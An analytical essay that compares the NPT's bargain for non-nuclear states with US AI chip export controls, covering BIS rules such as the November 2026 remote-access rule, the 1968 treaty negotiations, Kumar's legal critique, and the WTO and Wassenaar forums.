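# What the Non-Proliferation Treaty Offered Excluded States That AI Chip Controls Do Not

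## What are the two regimes, and whom does each exclude?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Nearly every state is now a party. Five of those parties may keep nuclear weapons, and the rest have agreed not to acquire any. Under United States export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, one government decides which countries and companies may obtain the advanced processors that developers use to train and run AI models.

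Both regimes let some states have a technology freely and restrict others, and writers on AI policy often cite the nuclear case as a precedent. States that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became members of a treaty, with a right to civilian nuclear technology and a pledge by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United States sets its chip controls alone and does not promise in them to limit its own AI. Whether other states will go along with the controls as they did with the NPT depends partly on how much the terms that the controls lack were ever worth.

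### The treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever its size, wealth or alliances, and nothing it does later can change that. India tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could join the treaty only by disarming first. It has stayed out, as have Israel and Pakistan. France and China also refused to join for more than two decades, but they had first tested before the cutoff, in 1960 and 1964, so they joined as nuclear-weapon states in 1992.

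Articles I to III set out the core duties. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving such weapons, building them or seeking help in building them. Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The five nuclear powers took on no such duty for their own plants. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

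Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises that parties will exchange the technology needed for it. Article VI commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The early treaty was a modest physical obstacle. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, compares it in Asterisk to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Several states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it, and under a basic safeguards agreement inspectors saw the materials and sites that a government had declared. Much of the practical obstruction came later, from exporters. In 1974 they drew up a list of items they would sell only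 under safeguards, and the same year saw the start of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states set voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. The nuclear regime therefore includes supplier restrictions of its own, and chip controls resemble those much more than they resemble the treaty.

### How a chip control works

The United States controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers. Suppose, for example, that a Malaysian-owned cloud company in Kuala Lumpur wants a thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that policy papers use as a standard unit of computing power. Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and the chip may never enter the United States.

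The controls therefore depend first on jurisdiction, which the United States claims over goods made abroad with US technology through the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item falls under US regulations if it meets both a product scope (what it is and which US technology went into it) and a destination scope (where it is going, or for whom). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a regulation of January 2025, applies the same two tests to AI models. For advanced chips, the destination scope now covers the whole world. Practically every leading AI chip meets the product scope because Taiwan's foundries depend on American design software and machine tools. A chip stays under US rules even after someone mounts it on a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

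BIS keeps a control list of goods that can require a licence. Advanced chips are listed under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a particular sale needs a licence then depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China (which for this purpose includes Hong Kong), Russia and Iran, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Where BIS requires a licence, it also announces whether it will review applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case.

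An end-use rule can still require a licence for a shipment when the destination alone would not. It depends on what the buyer will do with the goods or whom the buyer will serve, and it applies when the seller has "knowledge" of this, which in these regulations includes being aware that it is highly probable. Before November 2026, the company in Kuala Lumpur could have received its thousand chips without a licence, unless BIS had reason to count them as chips for a Chinese firm. Since then, the seller has needed a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia.

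The legal claim rests on American regulation alone and doesn't require another government's signature. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that relying heavily on the foreign direct product rule against foreign suppliers would be diplomatically and strategically risky, but that constraint is political.

### Measuring a chip

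BIS's rules use total processing performance (TPP) to measure how powerful a chip is. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition in each operation separately. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring lower merely because it works on longer numbers, which are slower to process.

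An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, with multiplications and additions counted separately, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. For a group of chips BIS adds up the individual figures and calls the sum "aggregate TPP". The threshold that matters most in the current rules is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

So 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, cross the threshold. 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which fit in four 72-chip racks, are also enough, according to the same article's table.

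### From October 2022 to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the modern chip rules on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, it added control-list entries, end-use rules for chip factories and supercomputers in China, and two new foreign direct product rules, and it barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese factories even with goods that US regulations did not otherwise cover. In a later notice, BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make the ones critical for military advantage.

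A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the definition of a controlled chip and extended the controls to more countries. The 2022 rule had considered how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. The 2023 rule replaced that criterion with performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Licence requirements now covered 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The additions included Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS added countries mainly because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert chips or gain access to them, rather than because of what those countries might build themselves, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing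 Equipment* (2023) explains. The rule also restricted companies based on where they were controlled, requiring a licence for chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the seller delivered them.

In its last days the Biden administration went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). It would have put every country into one of three tiers. Close allies could have bought chips almost without restriction, countries under arms embargo would have stayed shut out, and everyone else would have been in a large middle tier with a quota.

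According to the Carnegie Endowment, each middle-tier country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, or about 790 million TPP, and could double that by signing an agreement with the US government. A single company could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Cloud providers with trusted status could build beyond the cap, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained numerical parameters, of some of the most capable closed models.

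The rule put Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India in the middle tier, and several of them complained. It described no way for a country to move into the top tier, and the Carnegie article argued that Washington should add one. Without one, the tiers were a little like the NPT's cut-off date, except that BIS could redraw them whenever it chose.

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the tiers never had any practical effect. The text stayed in the regulations until the rule of November 2026 removed it, although many accounts, including the *Toaster* article, say that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Older controls remained in force in the meantime. As late as 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that firms with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau still needed licences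 everywhere, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS had eased one restriction on China in January 2026, when its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that the bureau would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case.

### The rule of November 2026

Under the older controls, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it could apparently rent time on them in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. The National Law Review article attributes much of that demand to data centres built to serve China, with outright smuggling probably accounting for some of the rest.

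BIS announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 15 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order now requires in place of "artificial intelligence".) The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), went on public display on 16 November and took effect on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November. Three of its provisions affect who is excluded.

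The most novel rule concerns data centres. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share workloads, so splitting capacity among them does not avoid the threshold. An operator that starts renting capacity above the threshold to such companies after the chips are delivered must get its own licence, even if it had no part in importing them. BIS allows no licence exceptions here and reviews applications case by case. Sellers must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, the regulations presume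 that the seller had the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Operators that were already serving such companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. The only exempt use is a "commercial recommender system", the software that suggests products or videos, provided that the capacity serves nothing else and somebody files a report with BIS.

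The second provision adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries for which any shipment of advanced chips needs a licence. BIS says these five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to the National Law Review, BIS will judge each application on its effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

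The UAE has its own terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS applies a presumption of approval, and it waives the requirement when every recipient is on a list of entities it has cleared in advance. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) counts these terms among the rule's new licence requirements, while Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes them as preserving the favourable treatment that the UAE won when BIS amended its country groups in July 2026.

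Finally, the rule removes the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its tiers, its caps and its control on model weights. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips stays in place.

It is unclear how firm a legal basis the data-centre control has. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over rentals but that Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this history as reason to doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS says in the preamble that the phrase "for an entity" in its 2023 rule had always covered a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese, and it invites companies that read the phrase otherwise to report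 themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable. The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change. Neither Holland & Knight nor Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reported an amendment when describing the rule on 1 December 2026.

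### Denied, licensed, unrestricted

Chip controls now divide countries into three groups. Companies from denied states are generally barred from getting the best chips. These states are Macau and the members of Group D:5, most importantly China. Licensed states can get the chips only with US permission. They include the five countries of November 2026 and states in the Gulf, Central Asia and elsewhere that BIS had covered in 2023. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries that need a licence, which leaves roughly two dozen in this group after excluding the 22 under embargo. All other states are unrestricted, including India, Poland and Switzerland, whose chip supply the Diffusion Rule would have rationed.

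| Position | What the regime withholds | What could change the position |
|---|---|---|
| Non-nuclear-weapon state (NPT) | Nuclear weapons; civilian nuclear technology stays open under inspection | The state can withdraw on three months' notice; the 1967 date does not move |
| Denied state (chips) | The best AI chips, and large-scale rental of them abroad, unless BIS grants a licence | A new US rule |
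| Licensed state (chips) | Nothing outright; sellers must ask BIS first, except for US-headquartered recipients in the five countries added in November 2026 and pre-cleared entities in the UAE | A new US rule |
| Unrestricted state (chips) | No licence needed to buy, though its data centres may not rent freely to companies from denied states | Designation by the US Secretary of Commerce |

"Excluded" has three different meanings here. The NPT bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons but allows them civilian nuclear technology. They may build reactors and even enrich uranium, a process that can also produce bomb fuel. Robichaud observes that such a state can come within "a screw's turn" of a bomb without breaking its obligations.

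The chip controls bar a denied state from an input, which is nearly the reverse of the NPT's approach of prohibiting nuclear weapons while allowing peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule by military and intelligence dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, but the rule restricts the chips whatever they are for. A Chinese hospital group that wants to train a diagnostic model on rented H100s faces the same threshold as a weapons laboratory. The data-centre control exempts only one civilian use of large-scale computing, recommender systems.

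A licensed state faces a milder condition than exclusion, because its companies can apply for chips. Malaysia may end up with every chip that its companies apply for, but they have to wait, disclose information and accept uncertainty about the outcome. This burden falls unevenly, because a US-owned data centre in Johor is exempt while a Malaysian-owned one next door is not. The NPT has nothing quite like this. It ranks states, and a company's rights under it depend on where the company operates. Chip controls also apply according to who owns the company, so a Chinese subsidiary in Frankfurt is excluded even though Germany is unrestricted, and an American one in São Paulo is exempt even though Brazil is a licensed state.

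Even so, what a company in Malaysia or Brazil can buy now depends partly on how well Washington thinks its government polices chips. Two of the criteria for a licence are how well the buyer's government runs its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The November rule also warns that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions or a lower rank in the US control system.

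## Did the excluded states have a say in the rules?

Brazil has dealt with both regimes. Its ambassador chaired the meeting in Geneva on 23 January 1968 where governments gave their first detailed reactions to a complete draft of the NPT. Brazil disliked the final treaty, abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on it that June, and did not join until 1998. When the United States made Brazil a licensed state for AI chips in November 2026, Brazil had no vote on the decision and was not asked to sign anything.

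The Geneva body was the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. Its members took turns chairing its meetings, but the United States and the Soviet Union were permanent co-chairmen and wrote the drafts. Each had four allies on the committee, though France left its seat empty. The other eight members belonged to neither bloc: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt).

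### The demand for a balance

The idea of the treaty came from a state without nuclear weapons. Mohamed Shaker, a diplomat in Egypt's delegation in Geneva, later wrote a history of the negotiations, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980). It traces the treaty's guiding concept to a resolution that Ireland promoted and the General Assembly adopted in 1961.

Four years later the eight non-aligned members sponsored a resolution that set terms for the negotiation. The Assembly adopted it on 19 November 1965 as Resolution 2028 (XX) (UN General Assembly, *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1966). Under its five principles, the treaty should leave no loopholes for spreading nuclear weapons in any form and should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should also be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions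 to make it effective, and leave groups of states free to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

States could easily vote for a balance because the resolution did not say what the balance would include. Nigeria's representative said the nuclear powers must pay "the reasonable price asked by the non-nuclear States", by which he mainly meant protection against nuclear attack. The Congolese delegate wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons and start destroying the ones they had. Pakistan, which abstained, complained that the principles were so vague that they sounded like platitudes. It also argued that a ban on the spread of weapons should not wait for the nuclear powers to disarm, and Shaker reports that the United States took almost the same view.

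The eight sponsors disagreed among themselves too. In a joint memorandum of September 1965 they said that measures against the spread of weapons should be "coupled with or followed by" tangible steps to end the arms race. India and Sweden wanted the steps in the same package, and the words "or followed by" were for governments that would accept a later date. By August 1966 the eight had listed possible steps, including a complete ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material, a freeze and gradual reduction of stockpiles, and security assurances for states without nuclear weapons. They still left open whether these belonged in the treaty or in a declaration of intent.

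### How the text changed in Geneva

For most of 1965 and 1966, the two superpowers argued mainly with each other. The American draft of August 1965 allowed for a multilateral nuclear force, which NATO members, including West Germany, would have owned and controlled jointly. The Soviet draft of September 1965 ruled it out. The deadlock ended in October 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson and his secretary of state indicated to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the United States would drop the idea. By mid-December the United States had draft articles to show its NATO allies. The committee as a whole did not see a text until 24 August 1967, when the co-chairmen submitted identical drafts.

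Those drafts left Article III, on safeguards, blank. The members of Euratom, the Western European nuclear community, already ran an inspection system and feared that the IAEA would displace it. The Soviet Union objected that Euratom would be inspecting itself. American officials heard the Euratom countries' case at NATO meetings and came back with a formula that let the IAEA take account of regional systems. The Soviet Union accepted it on the morning of 18 January 1968, a few hours before the committee reconvened. Italy, Belgium and West Germany had no nuclear weapons, but their alliance with the United States let them influence the safeguards article before other non-nuclear states, such as Nigeria and Mexico, had seen it.

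The January draft also included several amendments that committee members had proposed in the autumn. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968) shows Fred Mulley, the British minister, going through them one by one at the meeting that Brazil chaired. More changes followed in March and May.

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty adopted in June 1968 |
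|---|---|---|
| Peaceful nuclear energy | The treaty does not affect the right to it | Parties must also help one another develop it, with regard for developing countries |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions, then a hope for mining and digging canals | Preamble only | Article V promises non-nuclear-weapon states any benefits |
| Disarmament | Preamble only | Article VI obliges parties to pursue negotiations |
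| Regional nuclear-free zones | Preamble only | Article VII preserves the right to create them |
| Amendments | Bind every party once enough have ratified | Bind only the parties that ratify them |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a conference decides on extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |

Mexico had proposed much of this. Canada's representative, E.L.M. Burns, credited Mexico's amendments of September 1967 with identifying what non-nuclear states inside and outside the alliances had in common. Romania, a Soviet ally, argued that the treaty should not force signatories to accept later amendments they disagreed with. In 1966, the eight had asked for periodic reviews.

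Mulley admitted Britain would have preferred a treaty of unlimited duration. He accepted the 25-year term because many countries wanted to be able to end the treaty if circumstances changed or if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. He thought the worry about disarmament was reasonable, and told the committee that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last".

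The co-chairmen categorically refused to reopen Articles I, II and III, according to Shaker, and accepted other amendments in weaker form. Mulley, for example, said Britain could not meet the duties that Mexico's original proposal on peaceful explosions would have placed on it, and he was pleased that the new wording avoided them. The eight's list of disarmament measures became a duty to negotiate, with no deadline. Shaker calls the improvements in the March 1968 draft "very meagre" compared with the number of proposals delegations had made.

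Non-nuclear states failed to get security guarantees into the treaty, although many considered them essential to a fair balance. In February 1966 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, offered to include a ban on nuclear attacks against parties that had no nuclear weapons on their territory. Egypt and Romania also proposed clauses, and Nigeria proposed an article promising help to a state under nuclear attack. Shaker recounts that the nuclear powers replied that the subject was too complicated for this treaty and that the treaty itself was the best security. After further complaints, they added a paragraph to the preamble recalling the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The Security Council addressed security guarantees separately in Resolution 255, which welcomed the intention of some states to assist a victim of nuclear aggression. It passed on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none, with Brazil,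 India, Pakistan, Algeria and France abstaining.

The United States and the Soviet Union also made sure that the non-nuclear states didn't meet separately until the text was final. In 1966 the General Assembly had approved a Pakistani proposal for a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states, though with only 48 votes in favour and 59 abstentions. The superpowers feared that opponents of the treaty would use the conference to organise, and they campaigned successfully to postpone it. It opened on 29 August 1968, two months after the first governments signed the treaty.

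The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and three of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee (Brazil, Burma and India) abstained. The sponsors had strengthened the accompanying resolution during the debate. According to a record of the Assembly's First Committee, they added that effective steps on disarmament must follow "as soon as possible". That wording was a recommendation, and the treaty itself contains no such requirement.

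The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, describes the final text as largely the product of negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. That is a fair account of who drafted it. Non-nuclear states couldn't change the central prohibition, although most of them supported it anyway. They did limit how long their promise would last, and they prevented the nuclear powers from amending the treaty without their agreement.

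### Joining, reviewing and leaving

A state that disliked the treaty could refuse to join. Signing announced an intention to join, but most governments became bound only when they ratified it, usually after a vote in parliament. More than fifty countries signed on 1 July 1968, and the treaty came into force in March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. Italy and West Germany did not sign until 1969, after the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia had added to their doubts. Japan signed in 1970 but did not ratify until 1976.

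Members can also leave on three months' notice, though they must give their reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Mulley thought this clause sufficiently protected any state's vital interests, which was partly why he considered a fixed term unnecessary. But a state that withdraws immediately raises suspicion that it wants a bomb, so the clause does little for a government that only wants better terms.

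The excluded states have more of a say at the review conferences. The parties meet every five years after three annual rounds of preparation, and a non-nuclear-weapon state has presided over each of the past ten conferences, according to IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. Non-nuclear-weapon states can't change the treaty there, but they can refuse to agree that the nuclear powers have kept to it. In 1990, the conference broke down over the nuclear powers' failure to conclude a complete test ban.

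The non-nuclear states had the most leverage in 1995, when the treaty's first term ended. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over that year's conference, and his UN colleague Rydell explain in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2005) that the treaty let a majority of the parties decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period or periods. There were 178 parties, so 90 could have made the treaty permanent for everyone. The Western nuclear powers and Russia spent years lobbying governments for an indefinite extension without conditions, and Dhanapala and Rydell write that the arguments for it "became curiously less important than the gathering in of the required votes".

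The Acronym Institute reports that around 25 non-aligned states wanted a shorter or renewable term but could not unite behind one option. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In return, the reluctant states got a set of principles and objectives on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution on the Middle East. These commitments were political, whereas the extension was legally binding. Non-nuclear-weapon states had given up the chance to let the treaty lapse, and since then their main choices have been to complain at reviews or to leave.

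### What a third country has instead

A government that objects to a US chip rule can write to BIS during the comment period, but the November 2026 rule was already in force when its comment period began. BIS can also act without consulting anyone. WilmerHale points to a provision that lets BIS write to an individual company and require a licence for specified items to particular people or destinations.

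A government can also support its companies' licence applications. BIS has published criteria for judging these, but it chose them itself and decides how much each one counts. A company refused a licence can appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, but Malaysia has no equivalent way to appeal against its place on the list. American courts offer little help either, because the main law behind the controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts them from the usual judicial review of agency rules.

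Governments can achieve more by bargaining directly with Washington. The UAE won its favourable terms this way, and the Diffusion Rule offered larger quotas to governments that signed agreements. But what a government gets depends on what it can offer, and it has no protection like the NPT's amendment rule if Washington later changes the terms. BIS changed its chip rules at least three times in 2026 alone.

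Congress may change the terms as well. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for two years and require congressional approval for individual AI chip licences. Members of Congress were contesting the president's control over chip exports, and no foreign government had a formal role.

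### Kumar's objection

In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, June 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes the legal case against this arrangement. He argues that countries need powerful chips to train competitive AI models, and that AI is changing medicine, farming, finance and government. The United States has ranked all other countries by how freely they may buy those chips. No international rule governs the ranking, no forum hears complaints about it, and the United States has no duty to justify it. Kumar concludes that the system undermines the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter and the right to development that the General Assembly proclaimed in 1986.

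He does not present the NPT as a fair alternative, because in his account it also fixed a hierarchy in place, which developing countries had some justification for contesting. He asks only for a publicly stated basis for classifying countries, a role for the affected states in setting the criteria, and some procedure for review. He cites the IAEA as evidence that international oversight of a technology with both civilian and military uses is possible, but notes that it doesn't inspect the nuclear powers the way it inspects other countries.

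Kumar mainly criticised the Diffusion Rule's three tiers, which BIS never enforced. The November 2026 rule makes his complaint more concrete because it names five countries. It also partly meets his first demand, since BIS gave a reason for choosing them and published its licensing criteria, but it makes no comparable progress on participation or review. Kumar thought the Diffusion Rule's comment period gave foreign governments no meaningful way to contest the rule's basic premises, and the same can be said of the new rule.

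Kumar's legal argument is weaker than his political one. Sovereign equality doesn't oblige any state to sell its goods to another, and the 1986 declaration is not a treaty. He accepts that states have a recognised right to control their exports and that international law limits it only modestly. But he describes that right as authority over what leaves a state's own territory, and many of the chips never enter the United States. When a Taiwanese foundry makes a chip for a buyer in Malaysia, Taiwan has the plainest right to control the export. The American claim rests on the foreign direct product rule, which is much easier to challenge than a refusal to ship goods from California.

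Kumar also acknowledges that the fairer criteria in his proposal would still sort countries into groups, and that the states with the most advanced technology would still have the most influence over what counted as fair. He thinks shared governance would be better than none. His example is the 1996 shift from CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export committee, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had more members and published its control lists.

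### The trade court and the exporters' club

Excluded states might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its main agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to restrict exports except through duties and taxes, and requires them to treat one another's trade alike. But Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations.

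In December 2022, two months after the first chip rules, China requested consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions. Three and a half years later, Kumar wrote that no WTO panel had yet applied the GATT to controls on AI chips.

China would have an arguable case if a WTO panel heard it. The United States has long maintained that each state is the sole judge of its own security interests, but a panel rejected that reading of the security exception in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that panels may review a state's use of the exception, though it left the state considerable discretion. The United States might well win even under that test, because it openly ties the controls to military competition with China. That reasoning applies less clearly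 to Brazil or Malaysia, since BIS's concern is that chips sent there might be diverted to someone else.

Even a win at the WTO might change nothing, because a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The United States filed such appeals after panels ruled in December 2022 against its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which it had also defended on grounds of national security.

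The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which some forty exporting states agree on which arms and sensitive technologies to control, gives one denied state, Russia, a veto. It works by consensus, and Kumar says Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies, including advanced semiconductors, since invading Ukraine in 2022. But members remain free to impose controls under their own laws, so the United States has gone ahead without an agreement. None of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 is a member, so they would have no say in Wassenaar's decisions even if it worked perfectly.

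The controls are no longer purely American. The Netherlands and Japan introduced export licensing for advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, and some analysts call this kind of cooperation among willing exporters "Wassenaar minus one". Both governments acted through their own laws, so the regime has some agreement behind it, but the agreement is among sellers, as it is in the nuclear supplier groups. The Dutch and Japanese measures concern the machines that make chips, while the United States alone imposes the licence requirements on finished AI chips for Malaysia and Brazil.

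### Consent, acquiescence and compliance

A state consents when it formally accepts an obligation it could have refused. It acquiesces when it goes along with a regime, perhaps by joining it or by not contesting it, without necessarily endorsing it. Compliance means only acting as the rules require. A company that applies for a licence because it fears the penalty is complying, whatever its government thinks of the rule.

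Every non-nuclear-weapon state that ratified the NPT legally consented to it. Under the law of treaties, consent is void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force, but not if it used diplomatic or economic pressure, even on an ally that depended on it. A government could therefore give valid consent in 1970 while privately resenting the bargain, which could fairly be called acquiescence in political terms. So could the decision of about 25 states that wanted a shorter extension in 1995 to let the longer one pass without a vote. India, Israel and Pakistan never consented, so the treaty does not bind them.

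The Netherlands and Japan can be said to have consented to their own chip controls, and perhaps so can a government that negotiates special terms. Elsewhere there is mostly compliance without consent. According to Kumar, foreign companies obey because BIS can put violators on its Entity List, a blacklist that can cut a company off from American suppliers. Losing those suppliers would threaten the survival of most technology companies.

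Malaysia's or Brazil's silence about a US rule is hard to interpret, because neither country had a formal opportunity to refuse. A government could stay outside the NPT by not signing it, but chip controls apply to a government whether it stays silent or protests. Nor has that government promised to keep following them. If a Malaysian data-centre company could buy equally good chips from a supplier that doesn't depend on American technology, Malaysia could allow the purchase without first withdrawing from a treaty.

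## What civilian nuclear help did the treaty promise, and how much arrived?

Malaysia has been a party to the NPT since 1970. If a supplier state refused to sell it a research reactor, Malaysian diplomats could complain that the supplier was neglecting its duty under Article IV, which non-nuclear states had strengthened in Geneva. They can't make that complaint when BIS refuses a licence for AI chips. The strength of the treaty complaint depends on what Article IV obliges suppliers to do and on what they have delivered since.

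### What Article IV says

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) provides in its first paragraph that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination". States with the means could already build reactors, and the paragraph stops anyone from reading the treaty's prohibitions as taking that freedom away.

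Parties must exercise the right "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a non-nuclear-weapon state that builds a bomb, or seeks help to build one, can't invoke Article IV. The condition doesn't mention Article III, which covers safeguards. A government that had hidden nuclear material from inspectors could therefore argue that it kept its rights as long as nobody proved it was making a weapon. The 1995 conference closed this gap, at least politically, by adding Article III to the condition in its statement of principles.

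Under the second paragraph, every party promises to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and know-how for peaceful use. Every party may also take part in that exchange. Parties that are able to must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, taking into account the needs of developing regions.

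That obligation is real but loose, because it specifies no supplier, sum, price or deadline. Suppose Ghana asked the United States for a power reactor and the United States declined. Ghana could say that the refusal was not the "fullest possible" exchange. The United States could answer that it helps Ghana in other ways, or that security or cost made this sale impossible. The treaty has no procedure for deciding who is right. Article IV also does not mention uranium enrichment or reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. These are the two civilian technologies that can also make bomb material, and most later disputes have been about them.

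Article III makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, but it also requires inspectors to avoid hampering economic or technological development. A state that joined gave up nuclear weapons and opened all its civilian nuclear work to inspection. In return, it got a strong claim to pursue that work without interference and a weaker claim to receive help with it.

### Help through the IAEA

Much of the help that poorer states receive comes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. A government and the Agency agree on priorities, usually tied to the country's national development plan, and the government proposes projects. The Agency then supplies equipment, visiting experts and training.

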